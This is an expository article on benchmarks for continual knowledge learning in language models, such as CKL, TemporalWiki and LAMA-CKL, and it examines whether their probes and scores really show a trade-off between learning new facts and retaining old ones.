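# Benchmarks for continual knowledge learning in language models, and whether they show the trade-off between learning and retention

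## What learning and retention mean for a language model's facts

Continual knowledge learning is the further training of an existing language model to teach it new or changed facts while keeping the old ones that still hold. Any fact the model can state without looking it up comes from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021) named the problem in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* and built a benchmark for it, CKL. In *TemporalWiki*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2022) built a second benchmark from the differences between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2024) added a third, LAMA-CKL, in *Train-Attention* because they thought the existing benchmarks did not clearly show the trade-off between learning and retention.

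Research on continual learning has long centred on the trade-off between learning and retention, as Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Continual Learning in Transition*. It is therefore odd when a benchmark does not show this trade-off. Either the benchmark measures badly or the trade-off is weaker than people assumed.

### Why facts go stale, and what an update does to the weights

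A language model's training text stops at some date, so it doesn't cover later events. The original T5, a Google model from 2019, learned from web pages collected that April, which can't include the result of the 2020 US election. Some facts it did learn have since changed, such as Cristiano Ronaldo's club, which went from Juventus to Manchester United in 2021. Other facts never change, such as Barack Obama's birth in Honolulu, and an update should preserve them.

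Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and give the model a search tool or a written memory, and Hou and colleagues describe the field as moving in that direction. Jang and colleagues argued in 2021 that the weights need updating anyway, because models of the time still produced false statements even when given correct documents.

Further training works much like the original training. The model predicts a missing or next word in, say, a news article, and the procedure adjusts each trainable weight slightly to make the actual word more likely, repeating this thousands of times. The same weights also store the old facts, and the plain procedure doesn't check whether an update damages them. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) attribute the interference between new and old knowledge to this sharing of weights.

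Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of earlier knowledge that can occur when a model is trained on new material. When Jang and colleagues trained T5 on a year of news, its score on facts that had not changed fell from 24.2% to 12.9%. Newer models have the problem too. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, then tested it on the first nineteen. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly if each lesson had repeated the bare statement, and 46% if each had used 24 varied examples. Retention depended on how they taught the later facts, with no clear effect from how they had taught the forgotten fact itself.

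*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happens inside a model when it learns new facts. It treats a fact as a key (the subject and what one asks about it) that retrieves a value (the answer). In its simplified model, each key is k = √α·μ + √(1−α)·e, where μ is a direction that all keys share, e is specific to the one fact, and α sets how similar the keys are. Training on new facts then pushes the internal state of every old fact in the same direction, at a rate of about −α times the average error gradient on the new facts. If the new answers all lie in one region of the vocabulary, the gradients point in similar directions, and the internal states of the old facts shift together toward the new answers. The model can then no longer read out the old facts, even though the positions of their states relative to each other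 barely change.

Once the model has learned the new facts individually, normalisation (a step that rescales the internal state to a fixed size) can pull the common shift back, so that the model can recall old facts again without rehearsal. But each old fact also drifts a little on its own, and this drift accumulates and causes the lasting damage.

Palit and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model. Training on invented people cut its recall of known facts from 87% to 28% within 80 steps, and subtracting a single direction from each weight matrix's update brought recall back to 77%. So the model still stored most of the facts it had stopped recalling. But the result comes from only one model, and the new facts were chosen so that their answers never appeared as answers to the old facts. In ordinary news, old and new answers will not be so cleanly separated.

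*A Deafening Silence* (2026) instead locates the damage in the output embeddings (the weights that turn the model's internal state into a score for each word or word-piece) of tokens that the new text rarely contains. The two accounts come from different set-ups and may both be right. Under both, answers that never appear in the new text are especially vulnerable, so a retention score will depend partly on which old facts the tester picks.

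### From a fact to a score

Benchmarks need facts in a form that a program can check. A fact triple is a fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). A probe is a test item in which the model must fill in the missing object, such as "Dante was born in ___".

Learning is how much the model's answers about new or changed facts improve after the update. For example, a model has learned if it completed "___ is the prime minister of England" with Theresa May before the update and with Boris Johnson after it, which was the right answer when CKL came out. Retention is how well the model still answers questions about facts that should not have changed, such as that Apple produces the iPod Touch. Many papers call these plasticity and stability. The probes for learning and retention make up the learning set and the retention set, and results on both are compared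 with those of the frozen model, which is the model before any update.

Benchmarks often score answers by exact match or perplexity. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer, so "Andrew M. Cuomo" is marked wrong if the reference is "Andrew Cuomo". Perplexity measures how improbable the model finds the right answer, and lower is better. For an answer of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is exp(−(1/N) Σ log p), where p is the probability the model gave each token. If "Florence" is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4; if the probability is 1/100, the perplexity is 100. Perplexity can therefore show a change long before the model's top answer changes.

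The probes go back to LAMA, a test that Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* to measure how many facts a model holds before fine-tuning for a task. For each relation they wrote one template by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]", then filled in the subject and left the object blank. The model ranked about 21,000 candidate tokens for the blank and scored a point if the correct one came first (precision at one). The researchers kept only single-token answers, because longer answers depend on text-generation settings that would make the measurement less clear.

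The relevant part of LAMA's four is T-REx. Its triples come from Wikidata, a public database of such facts, and an automatic procedure matched them to Wikipedia passages that state them. Petroni and colleagues used 41 relations with at most 1,000 facts each, 34,039 in all. BERT-large, the best model they tried, got 32.3% right. A baseline that always gives the relation's most frequent answer got 22.0%, so a model could get a fair share of BERT-large's score without knowing anything about the particular subject.

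A wrong answer also doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the fact. When asked where the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born, BERT-large gave Rome and Florence nearly equal scores, with the correct answer, Florence, second. The correct answer was among its top ten about 60% of the time. Each relation also has only one template, so a fact that the model would produce only with different wording counts as unknown.

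CKL took its retention probes from T-REx, keeping the relations that do not change with time, and LAMA-CKL took both of its sets from T-REx. For TemporalWiki, Jang and colleagues found that more than half of their facts did not fit LAMA's templates, so they just joined the subject, relation and object of each fact. The resulting text is not natural English, which is why perplexities in that benchmark run into the hundreds.

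### The update methods

Five methods are common. One is plain further training, which trains the model on the new text and allows all the weights to change. It has no protection for old facts and serves as the baseline for the other four.

RecAdam adds a penalty that grows with the square of each weight's distance from its old value. The penalty fades as training goes on, and the method does not require the original training text.

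Mix-review needs access to the old text because it mixes random samples of it into the new text. Training the model on old material again while it learns new material is called replay.

LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, whose product adjusts the layers they sit beside. K-Adapter also freezes the original weights, but it adds a few whole new layers and trains those. (For T5, Jang and colleagues froze only the half of the network that reads the input, so their "LoRA" still trained 403 million of 738 million weights.)

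Seo and colleagues see all the protective methods as ways to keep the weights near their starting values. That description fits RecAdam best. Replay instead limits changes in the model's predictions on old text, and Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forgetting in Language Models* that a large enough model can learn new data without changing those predictions.

### Four patterns in two scores

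Two scores allow four broad outcomes, and all four occur in the TemporalWiki results for GPT-2 Large. The table gives perplexity for the frozen model and then for the updated one, so a drop from the first to the second is an improvement.

| Update | Unchanged facts (retention) | Changed facts (learning) | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training on changed text, August to September 2021 | 386 → 409 | 365 → 284 | Learning up, retention down |
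| RecAdam on the same text | 386 → 358 | 365 → 253 | Both up |
| Training on all of Wikipedia, second monthly update | 357 → 389 | 416 → 437 | Both down |
| Training on all of Wikipedia, first monthly update | 386 → 379 | 365 → 360 | Neither moves much |

A trade-off should make retention fall as learning rises, but seeing this pattern does not prove there is one. The model may still store the old facts but have trouble producing them. The loss may also be unrelated to the new facts, if training for the same length on any text would have done the same harm.

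"Both up" is harder to interpret because it has at least three possible causes. Learning one fact may strengthen another that the training text never mentions, which is real transfer. The training text may also contain the old facts, so the model trains on them again. Jang and colleagues suspected something close to this when GPT-2 with Mix-review rose from 38.1% to 38.9% on unchanged facts, because that method feeds old text back into training. Or the model may only have got better at the format of the questions.

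Format alone can change recall scores a lot. In the OLMo experiment, recall of old facts first rose from 87% to about 93%, with no replay. Before training, the model had missed 54 of 422 facts. For 47 of those, it already ranked the right answer above every other possible answer, but ranked some continuation that wasn't an answer even higher. All the facts it newly got right were among those 47. Palit and colleagues conclude that training on fact-stating documents had made the model favour answers in general.

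TemporalWiki contains a check of the same kind. Jang and colleagues briefly tuned every model on 500 facts of each type that were not in the test, enough for the models to pick up the format. The frozen model's perplexity on unchanged facts dropped from 386 to 117, even though it had learned none of the tested facts. After this tuning, RecAdam's apparent gain in retention became a small loss (123 against the frozen model's 117), while its gain in learning remained (118 against 143). Mix-review and K-Adapter, which had also seemed to improve retention, did about as well as the frozen model. Jang and colleagues warn that the results depend a good deal on which 500 facts are chosen. Still, for this first update, most of the apparent gain in retention seems to have come from learning the format.

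When both scores fall, the usual cause is probably an update large enough to damage the model. GPT-2 trained on news at ten times the normal learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) fell from 38.1% to 23.0% on old facts and from 4.4% to 1.6% on new ones. If neither score changes, the update may have been too weak, or gains on some facts may have cancelled losses on others. The last row of the table is surprising because all of Wikipedia includes the text that improved the learning score from 365 to 284 when the model trained on it alone. The effect of the other four billion tokens somehow outweighed that improvement.

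### A trade-off within a method, and a difference between methods

A trade-off between learning and retention would mean that a given method loses more old facts the more strongly it is applied. This could be true even if one method beats another on both scores. So if a comparison of six methods found that the ones that learned most also retained most, that would not refute the trade-off.

Adaptation strength is how much a method is allowed to change the model. It depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the adapter size. A trade-off exists when increasing adaptation strength improves learning but reduces retention. Jang and colleagues varied the learning rate for T5 on a small news collection, and their exact-match scores can be used to check for both effects.

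| Method | Learning rate | Retention (%) | Learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | – | 24.2 | 8.9 |
| Plain training | 0.00001 | 19.2 | 13.6 |
| Plain training | 0.0001 | 17.5 | 15.2 |
| Plain training | 0.0005 | 14.9 | 15.9 |
| Plain training | 0.001 | 11.2 | 18.8 |
| K-Adapter | 0.0001 | 19.9 | 14.9 |
| K-Adapter | 0.001 | 16.5 | 19.6 |

In the rows for plain training, retention falls whenever learning rises. K-Adapter also loses 3.5 points of retention while gaining 4.7 points of learning. Yet at a learning rate of 0.001, K-Adapter is better than plain training on both scores. If each method is plotted as one point at that setting, learning and retention appear to rise together, even though there is a trade-off between them within each method.

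The remedy is to vary each method's strength and compare the resulting frontiers, the curves of the best retention reachable at each level of learning. Lin and colleagues did this for full fine-tuning, LoRA and their own method, which updates only a few slots in a large added memory. For most methods, stronger settings increased both learning and forgetting, up to a point beyond which learning got worse. Their method had the best frontier. When the three methods had learned new facts about equally well, scores on a separate set of questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after the sparse memory update. The comparison was not quite even, since the memory model has a different architecture and used a different optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), but it also forgot less when all three used the same optimiser.

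Lin and colleagues call the trade-off fundamental. Marek and colleagues dispute that. They trained two small models further on Spanish while penalising any change in predictions on text the models had generated themselves. The first model's original training had used 20 tokens of text per weight, and it still had spare capacity. It improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The second model's had used 17,000 tokens per weight, and it was near capacity. It could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. These results measure loss on running text, so they may not apply directly to single facts. If they do, a benchmark that shows no trade-off for a model with spare capacity and good replay could be correct.

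## Sorting facts into those to keep, replace and add

To score an update, researchers must first decide which facts it should keep, replace and add. In CKL, which sorts facts this way explicitly, plain training roughly halved T5's score on old facts and multiplied its score on changed facts by six. These results are less clear evidence of a trade-off than they first appear, because the two scores come from very different sets of probes and some probes seem to be in the wrong set.

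### How CKL built its classes

Jang and colleagues define the classes by comparing an old text with a new one. The old text is the data T5 had already been trained on, which consists of C4 (a web crawl from April 2019) and a May 2020 copy of Wikipedia. The new text is CC-RecentNews, a set of 221,779 news articles from May 2020 to April 2021, with about 168 million tokens. An unchanged fact appears in the old text and can't conflict with the new text. An updated fact has different answers in the two texts. A new fact appears only in the new text. Facts tied to a date, such as which club Ronaldo played for in 2010, count as unchanged.

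For the retention set, InvariantLAMA, Jang and colleagues hand-picked the 28 T-REx relations that seemed fixed. They then dropped probes whose answer wasn't a named entity and probes whose answer overlapped with the subject, since a model could guess the latter from the wording. This left 17,474 probes. They sorted facts by relation, so every birthplace and every capital counts as unchanged.

The learning sets took far more work per probe. A program generated questions from a news article, and a crowd worker picked one that asked for the most recent information and rewrote it as a sentence with a blank. T5 filled the blank, and one of eleven hired annotators searched C4 to check whether T5's answer was correct there. If it wasn't, the annotator looked for any other answer in C4. If the answer found in C4 differed from the article's, the probe went into UpdatedLAMA. If the annotator found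 no answer, it went into NewLAMA. If the two answers matched, the annotator discarded the probe. This produced 924 probes for UpdatedLAMA and 797 for NewLAMA.

NewLAMA-Easy is much larger, at 11,177 probes, because building it did not involve searching C4. Crowd workers only judged whether an article contained something people were unlikely to know before May 2020, then chose a sentence and a name or number in it to blank out. Software made the sentence understandable on its own and paraphrased it by translating it into German and back. The sentences stay close to the wording of the news articles, which makes them easier for a model that has just trained on those articles.

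### What happened to T5

In the main experiment, from 2021, Jang and colleagues trained T5 (737 million weights) for four passes (epochs) over the news. They tested the five common methods and one of their own, Modular, which freezes T5's encoder (the half that reads the input) and trains a second, smaller encoder beside it. The table gives the percentage of exact matches. The frozen model's scores on the new facts also come from Jang and colleagues.

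| Method | Unchanged facts | Updated facts | New facts | New facts (easy set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 24.17 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 10.32 |
| Plain training | 12.89 | 10.17 | 3.77 | 17.75 |
| RecAdam | 13.20 | 12.55 | 4.02 | 17.85 |
| Mix-review | 13.92 | 6.49 | 2.89 | 14.86 |
| LoRA | 16.58 | 12.77 | 4.52 | 19.56 |
| K-Adapter, 2 layers | 19.59 | 12.34 | 5.03 | 18.75 |
| K-Adapter, 3 layers | 19.76 | 12.66 | 4.02 | 19.00 |
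| Modular | 20.29 | 12.66 | 4.65 | 19.24 |

CKL does show forgetting, since every method forgot a good deal, but the methods that learned the most did not forget the most. LoRA, K-Adapter and Modular all learned more than plain training on every learning set, and they also kept more of the old facts. Mix-review learned the least and kept only one point more than plain training. RecAdam and Modular differ by one probe out of 924 on updated facts but by seven points on unchanged ones.

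Some of the differences between methods are too small to support a ranking. On NewLAMA, the frozen model got 15 probes right, plain training got 30 and the best method got 40. The paper also gives two retention scores for the two-layer K-Adapter on a smaller news collection, 18.2% in one table and 16.5% in another, at what seem to be identical settings. A difference of a point or two between methods may therefore be noise, though a difference of seven probably isn't.

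The adapters also beat plain training on GPT-2 Large, where Jang and colleagues averaged five runs. The two-layer K-Adapter scored 37.9% on old facts and 6.3% on new ones, against 35.9% and 5.8% for plain training. Mix-review, which had done poorly earlier, had the best retention of all on GPT-2. LoRA's lead over plain training did not hold with newer models, where Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* that it only matched full training, and only if the added matrices were large enough.

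It is also unclear how much T5 had lost. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on about 2.3 million T-REx questions, after which the plainly updated T5 scored 44.1% and the original T5 44.6%. On zsRE, a test whose relations don't occur among its training questions, the updated model scored 2.0% and the original 4.4%. Their explanation is that fine-tuning may have restored the old facts, or that the models relearned the answers from training questions that overlap with test questions.

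### Repeated text and repeated updates

Jang and colleagues then trained on a random tenth of the news for eight epochs instead of four. This took a fifth as many training steps, but plain training still led to a lower score on old facts, 11.9% rather than 12.9%. When they used only the earlier half of that tenth, again for eight epochs, the score fell to 9.7%. They conclude that seeing the same text repeatedly is a critical cause of forgetting.

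The last comparison doesn't quite support this, because both runs repeated their text eight times and differed in how much distinct text they used. Lack of variety would explain the result for plain training equally well, and it would fit O'Neill and colleagues' finding that varied lessons cause less forgetting. But it can't fully explain the results, since the two-layer K-Adapter retained slightly more on the smaller half (19.1% against 18.2%).

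They also split the same tenth by date and trained on it as two successive updates, first on news from May to November 2020 and then on the rest. Every method kept fewer old facts this way than with one combined update of the same total length. Plain training finished at 9.4% instead of 11.9%, and the two-layer K-Adapter at 15.8% instead of 18.2%. They suggest this may be because the learning rate restarts with each update.

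With plain training, the first update did nearly all the damage to the original facts, and the second lowered the score on them by only another 0.3 points. The second update did more harm to the news the model had just learned, as the score on facts from the first period fell from 20.6% to 14.4%. Mix-review was the exception, with its score on those facts rising from 15.9% to 17.2%.

### Are the unchanged facts really unchanged?

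CKL's 28 fixed relations include where a person works and which country they are a citizen of, though both can change during a person's life. The work relation is still fixed because its template is in the past tense, "[X] used to work in [Y]". If Pierre Trudeau once worked in Ottawa, that stays true wherever he worked later. Whether a fact is fixed often depends on the subject as much as on the relation, as with citizenship. That template is in the present tense ("[X] is [Y] citizen"), so the fact can change for a living person, but not for someone like Woodrow Lloyd, a Canadian politician who died in 1972 and appears in one of the printed examples.

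In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) independently sorted 35 Wikidata relations. Like CKL, they class citizenship, capitals and twin cities as fixed, but they class work location as changeable. They also counted how many correct answers each relation has. In their data, a person has on average 1.06 birthplaces and 1.35 citizenships, while a place has 6.4 neighbours and 9.1 twin towns. CKL has probes for all of these. One of its facts is that Illinois borders Kentucky, and a model that switches its answer to Indiana, which is also correct, loses the point even though it has forgotten nothing. Few people change citizenship and few countries move their capital in a single year, so having several correct answers probably distorts the retention score more than real changes do.

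Some probes have both problems. In CKL, the correct answer to a probe about the capital of the Roman Empire is "Rome". During plain training, T5's answer changed from "Rome" to "Constantino", apparently a truncated "Constantinople", which was also the capital for much of the empire's history.

The learning sets also contain odd cases, despite the annotators' work. NewLAMA includes the founder of bitcoin and the host of Ellen DeGeneres's show, neither of which was new information in 2020. On the bitcoin probe, plain training gave the right answer (Satoshi Nakamoto) after the first and second epochs but "Xiaobo" after the fourth, so a probe meant to measure learning measured forgetting. UpdatedLAMA lists the governor of New York as changing from Martin Van Buren to Andrew Cuomo. Van Buren held the office in 1829, and Cuomo had been governor since 2011, so the correct answer had not changed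 between the old text and the new. The paper prints only a handful of probes, chosen because Modular eventually answered them correctly, and they don't show how common such cases are.

A more direct approach is to sort facts one by one, using dated copies of Wikidata. *WikiFactDiff* (2024) does this for January 2021 to February 2023 and labels each fact as new, obsolete or static, which yields 327,000 updates. It also includes cases that don't fit keep, replace or add, such as a fact that stops being true without being replaced, or a team that gains a member without losing any.

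Automatic comparison can also mistake changes in a database for changes in the world. *MQuAKE* (2023) compared Wikidata from April 2021 with Wikidata from April 2023 and found that most of the differences came from changes in how the database classifies things. The *Encyclopédie*, for example, had changed from an "encyclopedia" to a "written work". The researchers therefore chose by hand six relations in which changes usually reflected real events. Some human checking seems unavoidable, but checking a list of candidate changes is far less work than searching C4 for every question.

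"Replace" is also less simple than it sounds. UpdatedLAMA gives credit for the new answer and doesn't test whether the model has given up the old one. In *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025), models that had trained on updated facts still judged the old statements to be true more than 97% of the time. The paper counts this as prior knowledge retained. For a probe about the current prime minister, however, it would mean that the model had added a second belief and replaced nothing. (A model that says "true" to everything would get the same result, so a test like this needs false statements too.)

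### Two scores on different scales

Even with every fact in the right class, CKL's retention and learning scores would be hard to compare.

| Set | Average answer length (tokens) | Answers that are people | Frozen model's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvariantLAMA | 1.3 | 6% | 24.2 |
| UpdatedLAMA | 9.4 | 61% | 1.6 |
| NewLAMA | 8.7 | 60% | 1.9 |
| NewLAMA-Easy | 6.1 | 49% | 10.3 |

Exact match penalises long answers heavily. If a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each token right, it will get a one-token answer right 90% of the time but a nine-token answer only 39% of the time. A model could therefore learn a good deal about the updated facts without its score rising much, whereas getting a single token wrong is enough to fail most retention probes.

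The sets also cover different kinds of facts. More than half of the retention answers are places and another 15% are languages, while most answers in UpdatedLAMA and NewLAMA are people. The blank usually comes at the end of a retention probe and at the beginning of a learning probe. The kind of relation also matters in itself. When Fierro and colleagues put a changed fact in the prompt, Llama 2 adopted the change 73% of the time for relations that vary over time and 57% of the time for fixed relations with one answer. The original LLaMA showed the opposite pattern, and these experiments didn't train the weights, so the size of the effect in CKL is unknown.

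How the losses compare with the gains also depends on whether the starting scores are taken into account. Plain training lost 11.3 points on unchanged facts and gained 8.6 on updated ones, which is nearly even in points. Relative to the starting scores, the loss was 47% of everything the frozen model got right in the retention set, while the gain was less than 9% of what it had left to learn in UpdatedLAMA. Both comparisons are accurate, but FUAR, the ratio Jang and colleagues use to combine the scores, reflects only the first because it divides points lost by points gained.

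The unevenness also appears outside CKL. *EvoWiki* (2024) sorts facts into stable, evolved and uncharted, and a Llama model answering from memory got 31.6% of the stable facts, 7.0% of the evolved and 10.8% of the uncharted right. It appears even between CKL's own two learning sets, which were built by the same procedure. Plain training reached 10.2% on UpdatedLAMA and 3.8% on NewLAMA, and the gap remained when Jang and colleagues compared only probes with the same people as answers. They think the gap exists because the new facts are more detailed. For example, Tim Walz is the answer both to an UpdatedLAMA probe about who is governor of Minnesota this year and to a NewLAMA probe about which governor of Minnesota is calling for the evacuation of St. Paul.

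The obvious control is to draw the learning and retention sets from the same relations, with the same templates and answers of similar length. The learning set could cover countries whose head of government changed during the year, and the retention set countries where it didn't. WikiFactDiff's labels would make this fairly easy. The starting scores would still differ, because a model can't know an election result in advance. It would therefore help to report the share of known facts lost and the share of unknown facts learned, instead of changes in raw scores.

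Öncel and colleagues come closer to a common scale because all their questions are true/false or multiple-choice items generated from daily news. They divide the questions by whether they fall before or after the model's training cutoff. Five of six models improved on the older questions as well as the newer ones, the opposite of T5's result on CKL. However, a date doesn't show whether an old fact still holds, so this method separates earlier facts from later ones but doesn't identify facts that need replacing. The researchers attribute the gain on older questions mainly to old web pages that reappear in the new training text.

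### Getting hold of the data

Jang and colleagues' GitHub page has download links for the benchmark, the news collection and the models from the main experiment, but Seo and colleagues left CKL out of their 2024 comparison because it was "not publicly available". The links may no longer work, so anyone planning to use CKL should check the files first. Researchers could rebuild InvariantLAMA without them, since the paper lists the 28 relations and the facts come from T-REx. The 1,721 probes in UpdatedLAMA and NewLAMA would be much harder to replace. Seo and colleagues did reuse CKL's division of relations for LAMA-CKL, so the facts to learn and the facts to retain come from different relations in that benchmark too.

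## Keeping the training text apart from the retention questions

A retention score should show how much a model retains without further training on the same facts. If the new training text repeats an old fact, a right answer is only weak evidence against forgetting. TemporalWiki is a good benchmark for studying this because its training text and questions cover the same encyclopedia, and because two groups have run it with different results. In 2022, Jang and colleagues found that GPT-2's learning and retention scores moved in opposite directions more often than not. In 2024, Seo and colleagues ran the benchmark on a newer model and found that the scores mostly moved together, which they attributed partly to repeated facts. Some facts are repeated, but probably too few to explain the result. More likely, both scores depend on something largely unrelated to particular facts, such as how well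 the model handles the form of the questions.

### How TemporalWiki makes its text and its questions

To produce the training text, a program compares two consecutive monthly copies of English Wikipedia, article by article. If an article in the newer copy has an identification number that isn't in the older copy, the program takes the whole article. Otherwise it compares the two versions by paragraph. It takes a whole paragraph if none of its sentences match the old version, and only the sentences that differ if some match. It ignores deletions.

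The differences between Wikipedia in August and September 2021 came to 347 million tokens from about 306,000 articles, while the full Wikipedia had 4.6 billion tokens in 6.3 million articles. Updating GPT-2 Large on the differences took about 2.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with about 24 hours for the full Wikipedia.

The comparison works on sentences, though, and a sentence can hold several facts. In one of the paper's examples, the article on the Philippine lender LifeBank was updated to show 536 branches instead of 520. The updated sentence went into the training text, along with the statement that LifeBank has offices in Luzon, Visayas and Mindanao, which presumably wasn't new. New articles are included in full, even if some of their facts are old. The differences average about 1,130 tokens for each article involved, while the average Wikipedia article has only about 730. People probably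 edit long articles more often, but a good deal of old information still seems to come in with the new.

The questions come from Wikidata. For each triple in the newer copy, a second program looks up the same subject in the older copy. It labels the triple Unchanged if it finds the same relation with the same object. Otherwise it labels the triple Changed, whether the subject is new, the subject had no entry for that relation, or the relation had only other objects. Wikidata held about 2.8 billion facts, most of them unchanged, so Jang and colleagues drew a 0.1% sample and then discarded most of it.

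| Stage, August to September 2021 | Unchanged | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| After sorting | 514,017 | 1,209,272 |
| After matching with Wikipedia | 10,133 | 2,329 |
| After filtering | 6,935 | 1,776 |

The matching step keeps a Changed triple only if its subject has an article in the month's training text and that article contains the object's name. For an Unchanged triple, the subject's article can be anywhere in Wikipedia. The filter then removes triples whose subject contains the object or the other way round, and triples whose object is longer than five words. It also limits each subject to 1% of a set, and each relation or object to 5%.

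The training text overlaps with the retention questions because the rule for Unchanged facts does not exclude facts that appear in the training text. In TemporalWiki, Jang and colleagues matched these facts with the whole of Wikipedia. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), which extended TemporalWiki from four months to a decade, instead describes them as matched with unchanged parts of Wikipedia, which would have prevented much of the overlap.

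### Changed facts that were already true

Jang and colleagues warn that an edit to Wikipedia or Wikidata doesn't always reflect a change in the world, since editors also fill gaps. Their own examples for September to October 2021 show both cases. The actor Carlo Alighiero died in Rome on 11 September, and the basketball player Mario Chalmers signed with Indios de Mayagüez on 27 September, so both facts were newly true. Another Changed fact is that *Shang-Chi and the Legend of the Ten Rings* is a film, though it had already premiered in August. In yet another, the language of the novel *Out of Shadows* is Spanish. The matching sentence in Wikipedia mentions that the book "was later translated into Portuguese, Turkish and Spanish", with no sign that this happened in September. (A Spanish translation doesn't make Spanish the language of the book, either.)

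Figures from the re-test suggest that such cases are common. Seo and colleagues counted how many test facts had an evidence document in each month's training text. Of the facts that supposedly changed between October and November, 39.5% already had one in the September to October text. Each of the two earlier months' texts had evidence for about a quarter of the November to December facts. When they paired facts with documents, they searched for texts that contain both the subject and the object. If they counted the same way here, some matches will be coincidences, such as an article that mentions a player and his future club for some other reason. Even so, many facts seem to have been in Wikipedia well before Wikidata listed them.

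The Changed set therefore partly tests old knowledge. The frozen GPT-2 had trained on the August 2021 copy of Wikipedia for four passes, and in the first month its perplexity was slightly lower on the Changed facts (365) than on the Unchanged ones (386). The order reverses once the models have trained on the question format, so this comparison is weak evidence. It does show that the raw scores don't neatly separate facts the model had learned from facts it had never seen.

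### What happened to GPT-2

Each cell in the table gives the change in perplexity from the frozen model, first on Unchanged facts and then on Changed facts. A minus sign means improvement. Training was cumulative, so the models in the last column had been through four updates.

| Method | Aug–Sep | Sep–Oct | Oct–Nov | Nov–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training on differences | +23 / −80 | +53 / −80 | +115 / −53 | +34 / −87 |
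| RecAdam | −28 / −112 | +19 / −110 | +89 / −82 | +43 / −95 |
| Mix-review | −49 / −90 | +38 / −35 | +25 / −51 | −43 / −128 |
| LoRA | +0.4 / −32 | +3 / −45 | +31 / −29 | +4 / −44 |
| K-Adapter | −46 / −67 | −30 / −78 | −25 / −88 | −24 / −77 |
| Plain training on all of Wikipedia | −7 / −4 | +32 / +21 | −13 / −37 | +24 / −16 |

The five methods that trained on differences give 20 cells. The Changed and Unchanged scores moved in opposite directions in 13 of them, and both improved in the other 7. Three of the 13 are LoRA cells in which the Unchanged score worsened by about four points or less, so retention barely changed. K-Adapter accounts for four of the seven joint improvements. In the first month it lowered the Unchanged score from 386 to 340 and the Changed score from 365 to 297.

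Jang and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't have to sacrifice learning to preserve what it knows, because the protective methods did at least as well as plain training on Changed facts. RecAdam did so in every month, and K-Adapter was never more than 13 points behind plain training. But LoRA's results look very much like a trade-off. In all four months, it learned less than plain training, by 24 to 49 points, and kept more of the Unchanged facts.

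The last row of the table is a useful check on overlap, because all of Wikipedia includes the article behind every Unchanged fact. Yet the Unchanged score improved in two of the four months and worsened in the other two. Another pass may have added little, because the model had already been trained on nearly the same text four times and the evidence for any one fact was a tiny part of the whole. Still, if rehearsal strongly affected this score, the gain would probably be steadier.

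Practice with the question format made a much bigger difference. TemporalWiki's joined triples include text like "Florida State Seminoles women's basketball instance of basketball team", and Li and colleagues point out that a model trained on ordinary sentences may give the right answer a low probability just because the wording is unnatural.

The brief tuning on the format removed most of the first month's apparent gain in retention. After this tuning, the scores on Changed and Unchanged facts moved in opposite directions in 18 of the 20 cells. In the other two, the Unchanged score improved by about a point or less. K-Adapter had seemed to improve retention every month, but after tuning, it scored 3 to 7 points worse than the frozen model on Unchanged facts and 10 to 14 points better on Changed facts from the second month on.

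One result goes against this explanation. When Jang and colleagues scored the tuned models with F1, which gives credit for partly right answers, the scores on the two sets moved in opposite directions in only 9 of 20 cells, and K-Adapter improved on both sets in every month. But all the F1 scores were below 8%, and three of K-Adapter's four gains on Unchanged facts were about a tenth of a point or less.

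A test on ordinary text avoids the format problem. Jang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted proper nouns in 10,000 passages from the training text and in 10,000 from the rest of that month's Wikipedia. Plain training made the models steadily worse on the rest. K-Adapter and LoRA forgot less, but they learned the new text less well. K-Adapter therefore showed the trade-off here, though it had seemed to avoid it on the joined triples. Mix-review learned about as much as plain training and forgot the least, but its replayed text came from the August copy of Wikipedia, which is largely the same material as the passages used to test retention.

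However, format can't fully explain the Changed scores. After plain training or K-Adapter training, GPT-2 generally did best on Changed facts from the month it had just trained on. The format was the same every month, so the models must have learned something specific from each month's text.

### The re-test on TinyLlama

Seo and colleagues used TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters. They trained it on the differences for three successive months, from September to December 2021, with one pass over each. They used the first month's data to train their own method, TAALM, in which a second model weights each token of the training text by its estimated usefulness for later questions.

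The researchers behind LAMA-CKL expected training on the differences to raise the Changed score and lower the Unchanged score. But when they plotted the scores before and after each month's training, the two mostly moved in the same direction. They took this as a sign that TemporalWiki is a poor test of the trade-off between learning and retention, and built LAMA-CKL partly to provide a better one.

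The re-test differs from the GPT-2 experiment in several ways besides the model:

- The questions follow a fixed template, introduced because the joined triples had produced such high perplexities.
- A filter removed empty texts and texts made up mostly of symbols, which cut the training text from about 837,000 documents a month to 707,000.
- Every run used an adapter, either K-Adapter or QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at low precision, so there was no ordinary full training.
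- The plot compares each month's result with the model just before that month's training, whereas the GPT-2 table above compares everything with the frozen model.

Any of these could affect how the scores move, so the re-test doesn't overturn the GPT-2 results. But the scores didn't move in opposite directions in the re-test, even though its setting was fairly similar, and that needs explaining.

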